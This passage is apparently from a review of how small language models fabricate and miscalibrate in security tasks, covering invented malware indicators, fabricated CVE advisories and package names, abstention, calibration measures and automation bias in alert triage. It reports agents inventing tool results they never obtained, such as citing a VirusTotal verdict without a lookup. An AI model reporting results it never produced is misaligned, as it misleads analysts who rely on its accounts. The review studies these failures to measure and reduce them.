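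That change makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Comparing the output with the prompt catches a copied example but not a domain with one letter missing, which looks real and resembles something in the script. Kim and colleagues conclude that stronger models produce fewer obviously false indicators, but that the remaining errors are more plausible and may need closer checking. For example, GPT-5.6-terra had an F1 score of 81.9 for files when only the folder had to be right, and 61.4 when the whole path did. An analyst who searches the right folder for the wrong file name may conclude that a machine is clean.

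The scoring method affects how many of these near misses count as errors. For their main results, Kim and colleagues ignored any part of a web address after a question mark. When they required the full address to match, Ministral3-8B's precision on web addresses fell from 23.2% to 13.1%, while GPT-5.6-terra's fell only from 70.5% to 66.2%.

### Repairing a small model

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3-8B. They gave it tools for exact string operations, such as joining, reversing and decoding, none of which run the malware. They also trained it further on 1,823 worked answers written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then used reinforcement learning. The reward gave most weight to precision and recall, and the penalty for listing only wrong indicators was largest when the script contained no indicators.

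The two repairs together raised precision from 31% to 48%. They also greatly reduced the number of untraceable entries, so a larger share of the remaining errors were distorted or misjudged strings from the script.

Each repair improved different results. The tools cut prompt echoes sharply and raised recall on plain-text indicators from 67% to 73%. But recall fell slightly on indicators that needed standard decoding, partly because the longer exchanges led to more unusable answers. The training raised recall on those indicators from 17% to 22%. Recall on indicators that depend on the script's own logic stayed between 1% and 3% in every version.

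This is good evidence that a model can invent less without getting better at solving the hardest cases. The repaired model still could not work out most disguised addresses, but it replaced them with false ones less often. The results also fit the idea that fabrication is a smaller part of the errors left after repair. They do not show that those errors are overconfident, because Kim and colleagues did not compare confidence with accuracy.

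The reason the repairs worked is less clear. The version with tools also received an extra instruction that guessed decodings were "not acceptable", and that instruction alone may have discouraged some prompt echoes. The training scripts came from the same public collection as 383 of the test scripts, although no script appeared in both sets. The experiment covered only one model, and more than half of the entries from its best version were still wrong.

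### The same wrong address 206 times

A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) put an IP address into 336 harmless JavaScript programs and hid it in 12 increasingly difficult ways. They asked five models whether each program contained an IP address. The models could answer yes, no or don't know, and had to give the address if they answered yes.

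Four of the five models found the address every time until the researchers encrypted it. After that, all five almost always failed, even though each program included the key and the code to decrypt the address. In most of these failures, the model wrongly answered "no" without inventing any content.

The paper lists about 225 false findings, and 206 of them are the same address, 192.168.17.101. This is a private address, the kind that home and office networks use internally. Morales and colleagues suggest that models use private addresses as a plausible default when they cannot decode the real one.

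Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a false finding in 4.8% of about 4,360 queries, or roughly 209 times, while the other four models together gave about 15. Nearly all of the 206 answers with the address must therefore have come from Gemini, which suggests a problem with one model rather than a pattern across models. The prompt included an example of the required output. If the address appeared in that example, the answers copied it from the prompt and were not a learned default.

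The only small model in the study, Command-R7B, invented nothing. It answered "don't know" 625 times, whereas Gemini never did. It was also the worst at reading the programs, and failed on every one whose structure the researchers had heavily scrambled without encrypting the address. Poor reading and invention therefore do not always occur together, as the results for Gemma4-8B also suggest. All five models are now old, and the programs were far shorter than most malware, so the study is better evidence of how models fail than of how often current models fail.

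### Invented tool results

Many security systems are agents, meaning that they connect a model to tools, such as a log search or a malware lookup, and let the model choose which to use. The tools' results become part of the model's source, and an agent can invent those results too.

The security software company Elastic describes a case in which a model calls a malicious program "clean", citing a result from the service VirusTotal without contacting it. VirusTotal checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. To test for this, Elastic asks models about a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag as malicious, so the correct verdict is known. In one recorded run, the model looked up the file and correctly reported that 65 programs had flagged it.

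Elastic detects invented verdicts by checking the log of tool calls. If the log contains no lookup, the verdict has no basis, however convincing it sounds. An answer without the required tool calls can score at most 6 out of 10, even if it is right. Elastic lists invented verdicts among the failures its tests reveal, but does not say how common they are.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often four small open-weight models reported a tool result without having run any tool. Each model attempted 200 tasks, which involved calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools rather than security tools. The table shows the results.

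| Model | Runs with an invented tool result |
|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% |

These figures are lower bounds because the fixed rule used to identify inventions missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged in the same kind of runs. When the rule did flag a run, it was rarely wrong. Model size does not explain the differences, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model invented nothing, while the next smaller and next larger versions did.

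Much of the problem comes from the software around the model. The runs without a tool call that Gurram could examine in detail came from hosted models. In nearly all of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in a single output. The software accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer contained the model's guess at the result. When Gurram connected Qwen2.5-14B through its built-in tool-calling format, the share of runs with a tool call rose from 61% to 93.5%. Developers can therefore prevent many invented results by making the software run the tool before it accepts an answer.

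A tool can also run and return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked for values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made the tool fail every time. In their main test, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answers on what the tool returned. When the tool returned an error message, the model always reported the failure. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the responses were misleading.

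Those responses include inventions, but Sethi and colleagues also count cases in which the model passed on the unusable text as if it were the answer, or blamed a restriction that did not exist. Only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and warned that it might be unreliable.

The small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B showed the same tendency, with its rate of unsupported answers rising by 15 percentage points when the prompt included an instruction to rely on the tool's output. The most effective fix was having the model write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the rate of misleading responses across all failure types from 14.1% to 0.87%.

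An agent can accurately report that a search found nothing and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five ways of using a model to investigate security alerts. When the searches returned no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that came from real attacks. The agents had run the searches and invented nothing, but they took the lack of records as a sign that the alert was harmless, when they might have searched in the wrong place.

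## What do models do when the answer is not available to them?

When neither the source nor the model's memory contains the answer, the model should abstain, meaning it should decline to answer or say that the evidence is insufficient. Small models often give a specific answer instead, at rates that vary widely between models and depend heavily on the wording of the question.

### Asking about things that do not exist

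Researchers can test this by asking a model about something that does not exist. For example, they might make up an identifier in the correct format, such as CVE-2026-99417, confirm that it is not in the public catalogue, and ask the model to describe the flaw. Any product, severity or date in the answer is wrong, so researchers don't have to check each detail. Dasu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer to a solvable programming task may be a simple bug or a fabrication, but every attempt at an impossible task is ungrounded.

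Another method is to ask ordinary questions and check whether each name in the answers exists. Researchers use it mostly for software packages, because an attacker can register a package name that models tend to invent and wait for developers to install it.

Checking whether a model invented a package name takes more than one lookup. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 40,000 programming questions each. Churilov first compared the package names in the answers with saved lists, then repeated the check on the live registries. He counted a name as absent only if two lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He also recorded when each package was created, because a package registered after the model named it was still an invention at the time.

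The stricter check lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth, to between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions. Python code sometimes imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it, and 26 of the names that all five models had supposedly invented were correct.

A package name that exists can also be the wrong one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) flagged 179 package names from two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ninety of these names were in Python's public registry, but a classifier had flagged them for suspicious details, such as having few maintainers. Raj and Sahu regard them as lookalikes that a simple registry check would miss. However, 36 of the 90 flags were for "pil", and correct code imports the Pillow image library as PIL, so some of the flags may have been for correct answers.

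### Advisories for fake vulnerabilities

In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT on 100 real CVE identifiers and 100 fake ones. They generated the fakes at random and kept only those missing from the US National Vulnerability Database. They asked ChatGPT to write an advisory for each identifier, with the affected product, severity, publication date and a description. ChatGPT is not a small model, and the tests ran from April to June 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how often current small models fail.

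One evaluator judged that a reader could believe 96% of the advisories for real identifiers and 97% of those for fake ones. The advisories for real identifiers were no more trustworthy than those for fake ones, since 95 of the 100 descriptions had nothing to do with the actual flaw and none closely matched it. ChatGPT did not flag any of the 100 fake identifiers as invalid. The wording of the advisory prompt may have contributed, because it allowed only the labelled fields in the output, which left no place for a warning.

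Abdullah and colleagues then gave ChatGPT advisories and asked for the matching identifiers. It was right for 94 of the 100 real advisories. Given the advisories it had written itself for the same 100 identifiers, it returned the original identifier only once, which is unsurprising because most of those advisories described the wrong flaw. The test went from identifier to advisory and back, so it does not show how much the answers would vary if the same question were repeated.

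When ChatGPT had to name the flaws described in the advisories for fake identifiers, 10 of its 100 answers were real identifiers. This result is more troublesome because an invented flaw can end up with a real identifier, which would pass a lookup.

### Small models and ATT&CK codes

No comparable test of small models on nonexistent CVE identifiers appears to have been published in 2026. The closest test used real ATT&CK codes that the model had not learned. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (Iyer, 2026) trained a model with 0.9 billion parameters on a dictionary of 622 techniques and withheld 50 others. After five passes through the dictionary, the model correctly named at least 97% of the dictionary techniques it was tested on, but none of the withheld ones.

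The model answered with the names of other real techniques. For example, it called T1001.001 "Protocol or Service Impersonation", a closely related entry, instead of "Junk Data". Catching this error requires checking that the name matches the code, not just that the name exists. The error is more like attaching CVE-2023-3519 to the wrong break-in than inventing an identifier.

This model is too weak to represent the larger models that organisations use. Even when Iyer put the correct entry in the prompt, the model used it properly in at most 2 of 50 answers.

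A model can also invent the name. *CyberLLM-FINDS 2025* (2026) includes a transcript in which a model trained further on security material described T1110, whose real name is Brute Force, as "Process Enumeration and Mimikatz use in a targeted attack". When asked whether T1110 was a brute-force attack, the model answered no and gave it yet another name. A single transcript can't show how often this happens.

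### Impossible tasks and missing packages

Dasu and colleagues wrote two main kinds of programming request. Some ask for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others ask for something plausible that does not exist, such as a software package that nobody has published. The table shows how often models of different sizes failed.

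| Model size | Number of models | Theoretically impossible | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and above | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Failures here include confident inventions, hedged answers, responses that performed a different task from the one requested, and a few that never reached an answer. The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 solvable requests, so they were not refusing indiscriminately.

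The uneven improvement suggests that better reasoning helps with one kind of request more than the other. A model can deduce that it cannot count distinct items without a record of earlier ones, but it needs the registry to tell whether anyone has published a Rust package called serde_ultra, because the name is plausible. CVE identifiers also have to be looked up, since a plausible one may not exist.

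That explanation is plausible but not proven. Larger models may have memorised more of the famous impossibility results. The size groups also differ in other ways. The four smallest models are coding models from 2023 and 2024, and Dasu and colleagues ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form.

The fairest comparison is between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which share a training method. The larger model failed on 26% of the theoretically impossible requests and the smaller one on 30%. On plausible but nonexistent items, they failed about equally often, at 80% and 79%.

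One model, MiniMax-M3 (428 billion parameters), did much better on nonexistent items, failing on only 31% of them. But on 28 of the benchmark's 361 prompts, it reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. Eight of those prompts had a solution.

### The wording of the question

Models are more likely to invent something when the question assumes that it exists. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They questioned six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and counted any answer other than an abstention as a failure. The models failed 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed.

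The differences between models were larger still, with Llama 3.1 8B failing on 7.3% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B on 73.3%. However, models that abstained more often on nonexistent terms also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so a low failure rate may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

Programming requests show a similar effect. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested failed on 64% of requests presented as examples for internal documentation, but on 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. They failed on 14% of requests that misspelled the name of a real package, but on 94% of requests for correctly spelled JavaScript packages that did not exist. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes the same problem in code review, where models report vulnerabilities in harmless code because the request implies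 that it contains some.

Trick questions overstate how often models invent things in ordinary work. Raj and Sahu's coding assistant let Llama 3.1 8B try again when its first answer contained a flagged package. Even so, the model failed on 40–73% of requests designed to elicit invented packages, compared with 0–10% in the routine categories. The same model failed on only 7.3% of Jung and Gonen's questions, so a low failure rate on one kind of trick question does not guarantee a low rate on another.

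### Missing details in detection rules

Sometimes the source covers the subject but lacks one detail that the output requires. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave 27 open-weight models a description of a network and its known vulnerabilities, and had them write rules for Snort, a program that searches network traffic for attacks. A Snort rule must state where the traffic comes from, but the attacker's address is usually unknown. A model can write "any" instead, which is in effect a form of abstention. Most of the rules used "any".

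Di Filippo and colleagues counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that was not in the network description or cited a CVE unrelated to those supplied. They found that 2.81% of rules were hallucinated. The share rose to 12.91% when the models also received sample exploit code for the vulnerabilities, and most of the errors involved IP addresses.

The models did not necessarily invent these addresses. Exploit code often contains sample addresses, and Di Filippo and colleagues suggest that the models copied some of them, much as models reading malicious scripts copied addresses from their instructions. Other addresses may have come from public rules in the training data. The models with fewer than 4 billion parameters wrote no valid rules, so the percentages apply only to larger models.

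### Knowledge and willingness to answer

Two models can be correct equally often and still differ in how often they give false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both described 38.8% of the items correctly. Llama described 30.0% falsely and abstained on the remaining 31%, whereas Gemma described 58.7% falsely and abstained on less than 3%. The drawback of caution is that it can leave many questions unanswered. GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer 56% of the questions.

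Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to see how they choose between answering and abstaining. Before writing anything, a model assigns a score to every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score for a token that begins an abstention from the highest score for any other token:

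margin = highest answering score − highest abstaining score

For example, if "The" scores 12.0 and "Unanswerable" scores 9.5, the margin is 2.5 and the model will probably answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models distinguished them from answerable ones to some extent. But it still favoured answering 27% of them, with individual models ranging from 11% to 41%. Early in the calculation, some parts of each model pushed towards answering. Later, other parts pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly. A small classifier that used the activity of these parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding when to answer.

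Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to act on it. The classifier's success supports this for some questions, but the internal signals are imperfect, and some of the 27% may have produced no such signal. Many of the questions also came with a passage that lacked the answer, which a model can detect from the text, whereas a fake CVE identifier offers no similar clue.

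### Why these tests cannot separate the two failures

A confident answer to an unanswerable question is a failure of both grounding and confidence, because the question doesn't support the answer and the confidence is too high. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), models answered multiple-choice clinical questions that lacked essential information. One of the options was "insufficient information", but Mistral-7B chose a different option 76% of the time. Its mean confidence was 0.997.

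When a model describes a nonexistent item as real, it also invents the details. Suppose a model receives 100 fake CVE identifiers, describes 60 of them as real flaws, and states 90% confidence in each description. All 60 descriptions are fabricated, and the model looks overconfident, as any model would on a set of only wrong answers.

Suppose the same models also answer questions about real vulnerabilities, again with 90% confidence, and the first is right 90% of the time but the second only 50%. The first model is overconfident only when the vulnerability does not exist, while the second is overconfident about real vulnerabilities too. Their scores on the fake identifiers were identical, so we can tell them apart only by using questions that have real answers.

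## How is overconfidence measured?

To measure overconfidence, an evaluator needs a set of answers marked right or wrong and a confidence score for each one. A model may look overconfident on one kind of score and not on another.

### Four sources of a confidence score

Anyone who runs a model locally can obtain all four scores in the table, but some hosted services withhold the token probabilities.

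| Score | How to obtain it | Local model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Record the probability of each token as the model writes | Yes | Only if the provider returns them |
| Sampling consistency | Repeat the question and count matching answers | Yes | Yes, but each repeat costs money |
| Certainty of wording | Have people or software rate the text | Yes | Yes |

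Verbalized confidence, which the model states in its answer, is the easiest measure to collect. For example, under Canale's prompt for judging alerts, the model must give a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The model generates this score the same way as the rest of its answer and may give the same score every time.

An evaluator has to combine the token probabilities into a single score. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) multiplied them to get a score for each type of item that a model extracted from a threat report. Suppose a model writes CVE-2023-3519 as four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. The model's confidence is the product of these, 83%.

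This score depends on the answer's length as well as the model's certainty. If the answer lists two identifiers with the same token probabilities, the product falls to 0.69. The score also depends on wording. A model may split its probability between APT29 and Cozy Bear, two names for the same hacking group, so each name gets a low score even though both are correct.

Mezzi and colleagues used hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but they could calculate this score only for OpenAI's GPT-4o because the Google and Mistral services did not provide token probabilities.

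Measuring sampling consistency requires several runs with some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Qian repeated each extraction five times at a temperature of 0.7. An identifier that appears in four of the five runs has a consistency of 80%. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most probable token at every step, so its answers usually match whether or not they are correct. When Canale reran 169 alerts at a temperature of 0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every alert the same verdict as before, although many of those verdicts were wrong.

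Incident summaries and chat answers rarely include percentages, so readers have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. One way to measure that confidence is to convert phrases into numbers. Suppose readers take "possibly" to mean 30%, "probably" to mean 75% and an unhedged statement to mean 95%. If a model makes 100 unhedged statements and 80 are correct, its wording is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The conversion is the least reliable step because readers disagree about what "probably" means.

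Abu Ahmad and colleagues, who studied models trained on scientific papers, scored the assertiveness of whole paragraphs. Paragraph scores work for comparing models, but a paragraph can contain both a hedged claim and a firm one, so an evaluator needs to score each claim separately to compare wording with accuracy.

Kramer and colleagues had 18 security analysts at Google compare pairs of summaries of real incidents. The analysts preferred the human-written summary to the fully automatic one 61% of the time. Such preferences do not measure certainty, because they may reflect completeness or style as much as whether the wording was too firm.

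### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy is well calibrated. The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bands by confidence, often ten bands of 10 percentage points each. The evaluator then finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

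ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means the sum over all bands.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence, and half of each group are correct. The gap is 0.40 in the first group and 0.10 in the second:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28

The Brier score does not use bands. It takes the difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, squares it, and averages the results:

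Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a correct answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The example therefore gives:

Brier score = (30 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.35

The best possible value of both measures is zero. A model that stated 50% for every answer would get a Brier score of 0.25, and the model in the example does worse than that.

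Neither measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. If a model states 50% confidence in every answer and 78% are correct, its ECE is also 0.28, but the model is underconfident. An evaluator also has to report average confidence and accuracy to show overconfidence. In the original example these are 78% and 50%, so the model is overconfident by 28 percentage points.

### Calibration and ranking

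Confidence scores can be far too high and still be useful for sorting answers. If correct answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, an analyst can accept the highest-scoring answers and check the rest.

The risk-coverage curve measures this. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps the first k, and calculates two numbers:

coverage = k / N

risk = wrong answers among the first k / k

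Repeating this for every value of k gives the curve. If the ranking is good, risk is low when coverage is low and rises as less confident answers are added. The area under the curve summarises the result in one number, and a smaller area is better.

The next table compares the model from the example with a second model that has the same stated confidence and the same number of correct answers. The only difference is that more of the second model's correct answers are in the high-confidence group.

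| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at 90% confidence | 30 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Correct at 60% confidence | 20 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 50% | 33% |

The two models have the same ECE, but only the second model's scores help an analyst decide what to check. The Brier score reflects some of this difference because it combines calibration and ranking.

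The two properties can differ much more than this. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it states 99% confidence in every correct answer and 95% in every wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, because every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. But all the answers fall into the band from 90% to 100%, where average confidence is 97% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 0.47.

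Calibration is also easier to repair. With enough labelled answers, a developer can work out how often answers at each confidence level are correct and replace the model's figures with those rates. For the second model in the table, 90% would become 67% and 60% would become 25%, and the order of the answers would stay the same. For the first model, both figures would become 50%, so its scores would be well calibrated but still useless for sorting correct answers from wrong ones.

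### How accuracy affects the measures

ECE depends on how many answers are correct, so it can change even if the model's stated confidence stays the same. The table shows this for a model that states 90% confidence in every answer.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.57 |

If accuracy falls because the questions are harder, a larger ECE shows that the model is more overconfident on those questions, because its confidence scores did not fall as they should have. But accuracy can also fall because the gold labels are too narrow and exclude correct answers. When Qian rescored one group of answers with corrected labels, the ECE fell from 0.62 to 0.38 with no change in the confidence scores.

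Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on accuracy as well as stated confidence, which complicates comparisons between small and large models. If both state 90% confidence in every answer and neither is right more than 90% of the time, the less accurate one has the larger ECE. A report that small models are more overconfident might therefore mean only that they make more errors. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately would show which of the two differs.

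### An audit on 350 threat reports

Mezzi and colleagues published the first calibration results for models that extract information from full-length threat reports. Earlier tests had used sentences or short paragraphs. The 350 reports in this audit average about 3,000 words, and the longest has more than 21,000.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. Each model had to extract the attacking group, the campaign (the group's name plus a start date), the CVE identifiers the group exploited, and the attack vector (the way in, such as a malicious attachment). The prompt listed the permitted names for the attack vector.

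They tried three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only instructions, and in the few-shot condition it also received worked examples. In the third, they fine-tuned the model by training it further on reports with correct answers. They kept 30% of the data for testing in the few-shot and fine-tuned conditions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the only model for which they could measure calibration.

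| Item | Precision, zero-shot | Precision, few-shot | Precision, fine-tuned | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, few-shot | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Attacking group | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| CVE identifiers | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack vector | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Worked examples increased the ECE for all four items, and fine-tuning increased it for three. The Brier scores followed a similar pattern. Those for campaigns, for example, were 0.26, 0.28 and 0.48.

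Lower accuracy explains part of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE). For campaigns, fine-tuning reduced precision by 14 points, which alone would raise the ECE by at most 0.14, but the ECE rose by 0.23. For CVE identifiers, worked examples raised both precision and ECE, so lower accuracy cannot explain the worse calibration there.

The paper describes the models as overconfident, but some of its calibration errors are too large to come from overconfidence alone. With worked examples, 74% of the CVE identifiers were correct. If the model had been 100% confident in every answer, the ECE would have been only 0.26, but it was 0.35. Some correct answers may have had low scores, which can easily happen when a score is the product of many token probabilities. Alternatively, the calibration test may have used a stricter definition of a correct answer than the precision figures did. Underconfidence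 would also matter in practice, because software that discards low-scoring items would drop some real vulnerabilities.

The clearest overconfidence appeared in a separate task, where the models received a group's name and description and had to supply other facts about it from memory. After fine-tuning, none of the CVE identifiers GPT-4o gave were correct, and its ECE was 0.91. When no answers are correct, the ECE equals the average confidence, so GPT-4o's average confidence in these wrong answers was 91%.

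However, the paper gives a Brier score of 0.98 for the same test. If every answer was wrong and the average confidence was 0.91, the score could not be higher than 0.91, because it would be the average of the squared confidences, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The paper may have calculated the two measures differently, so small differences between its figures deserve little weight.

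Mezzi and colleagues also gave each model the same input ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. They calculated a range for each average score, and the widest was 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. They regard even this variation as a problem, since two runs on the same report could lead a team to patch different flaws. Individual answers can also change while the average stays the same, and the ranges would not show this. The repeated runs did not produce a confidence score for each answer, so they measure the models' stability rather than their calibration.

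The audit is weak evidence about small models because all three models it tested are large and date from 2024, and its calibration results come from only one of them. The audit's method is easier to apply to small open-weight models, because token probabilities are always available when a model runs locally.

### Confidence thresholds in alert triage

A confidence score has its most direct effect when software acts on it. In Canale's triage tests, the model labels each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and gives a confidence score. The software closes the alert if the verdict is benign and the confidence is at least 0.7. A stricter rule requires a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9 from the detection system that raised the alert.

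The 0.7 rule would close some real attacks even with a perfectly calibrated model, because 3 in 10 verdicts with a confidence of exactly 0.7 would be wrong. The models tested were not well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than stating 50% for every alert, and the larger Gemini 4 had a score of 0.18.

Canale's counts for a day and a half of simulated alerts imply that, under the stricter rule, Flash-Lite closed about 38 false alarms and 17 alerts whose evidence included a real attack. At most about 69% of these verdicts were right, although the model stated at least 90% confidence in each.

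That percentage depends on how common attacks are. More than half of the simulated alerts came from real attacks, a far larger share than most security teams would see. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 alerts came from real attacks, and Flash-Lite closed the same share of those alerts and of false alarms as in the test. It would close about 770 alerts, and more than 99% of those decisions would be right, so a stated confidence of 90% would look too low. But it would also close about three of the ten alerts from real attacks. A team that checked only calibration would miss this, so it also needs to know what share of alerts from real attacks the model closes.

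A confidence threshold cannot separate answers that all have the same confidence. The 4-billion-parameter models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every training example contained that figure. All their benign verdicts therefore met both the 0.7 and the 0.9 confidence limits, and only the limit on the risk score could stop an alert from closing. With a confidence limit of 0.95, the software would have closed no alerts.

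Canale suggests leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and calculating confidence from the token probability of the verdict, adjusted with labelled alerts. This method would suit a local model, but the study did not test it.

### When analysts rely on the verdict

Many organisations have a person check the model's verdict, which helps only if that person is willing to disagree with it. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), people who work in security operations ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations. The study links their concerns to unequal consequences, since a missed attack does far more damage than a false alarm, which an analyst can review and discard.

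Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

The Russian article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) reports that analysts who were told "safe" by an AI system missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it. This figure probably comes from a trial at Microsoft, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In that trial, analysts missed 46% of malicious emails when an AI agent had wrongly marked them as harmless, 2.7 times the 17% missed by analysts who did not see the agent's verdicts.

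In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email. A control group saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. A third group also saw no verdicts, but the agent had sorted their emails to put those it classified as malicious first.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create errors. For some malicious emails, he changed the verdict to harmless and added an explanation written for a harmless email of the same kind. Each analyst's 25 emails included one such error and one harmless email wrongly marked as malicious. The table shows how often the analysts were wrong.

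| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for emails marked harmless were statistically significant. The analysts tended to accept the agent's verdict when it marked an email harmless, which prevented many false alarms but caused more missed attacks. They did not simply accept its verdict when it marked an email malicious.

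The agent was not overconfident in this trial. Bono told the analysts that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. These rates matched the emails they judged, where 4 of the 5 malicious verdicts and 19 of the 20 harmless ones were right. The analysts had accurate figures and still missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had marked harmless. Good calibration therefore does not guarantee that people will catch the remaining errors, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias.

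Relying on the agent may have been reasonable. Among the 20 emails marked harmless, an analyst who saw the verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms on average and missed about 0.3 more attacks. On those emails alone, a missed attack would have to be about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm before the verdicts did more harm than good. The trial's bonus scheme rewarded correctly identifying an attack only four times as much as correctly identifying a harmless email. In a real company, one successful attack could easily do more harm than 14 false alarms.

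The 2.7-fold difference may not come entirely from the verdicts. Analysts who saw the verdicts also received the wrongly marked attack late in the queue, among 19 harmless emails, whereas the control group received its emails in random order. The errors were artificial, and each analyst saw only one wrongly marked attack.

The trial also did not compare confident verdicts with hedged ones, so it cannot show how much the firmness of a verdict matters. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment that would vary the confidence indicators analysts see while they judge alerts under time pressure.

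Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it considers harmless without human review, because analysts usually agree with it and reviewing the emails takes time. But when the agent wrongly labelled attacks "harmless", analysts who saw that verdict still caught 54% of them, all of which automatic closing would have missed.

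## What are the errors made of when models read threat reports?

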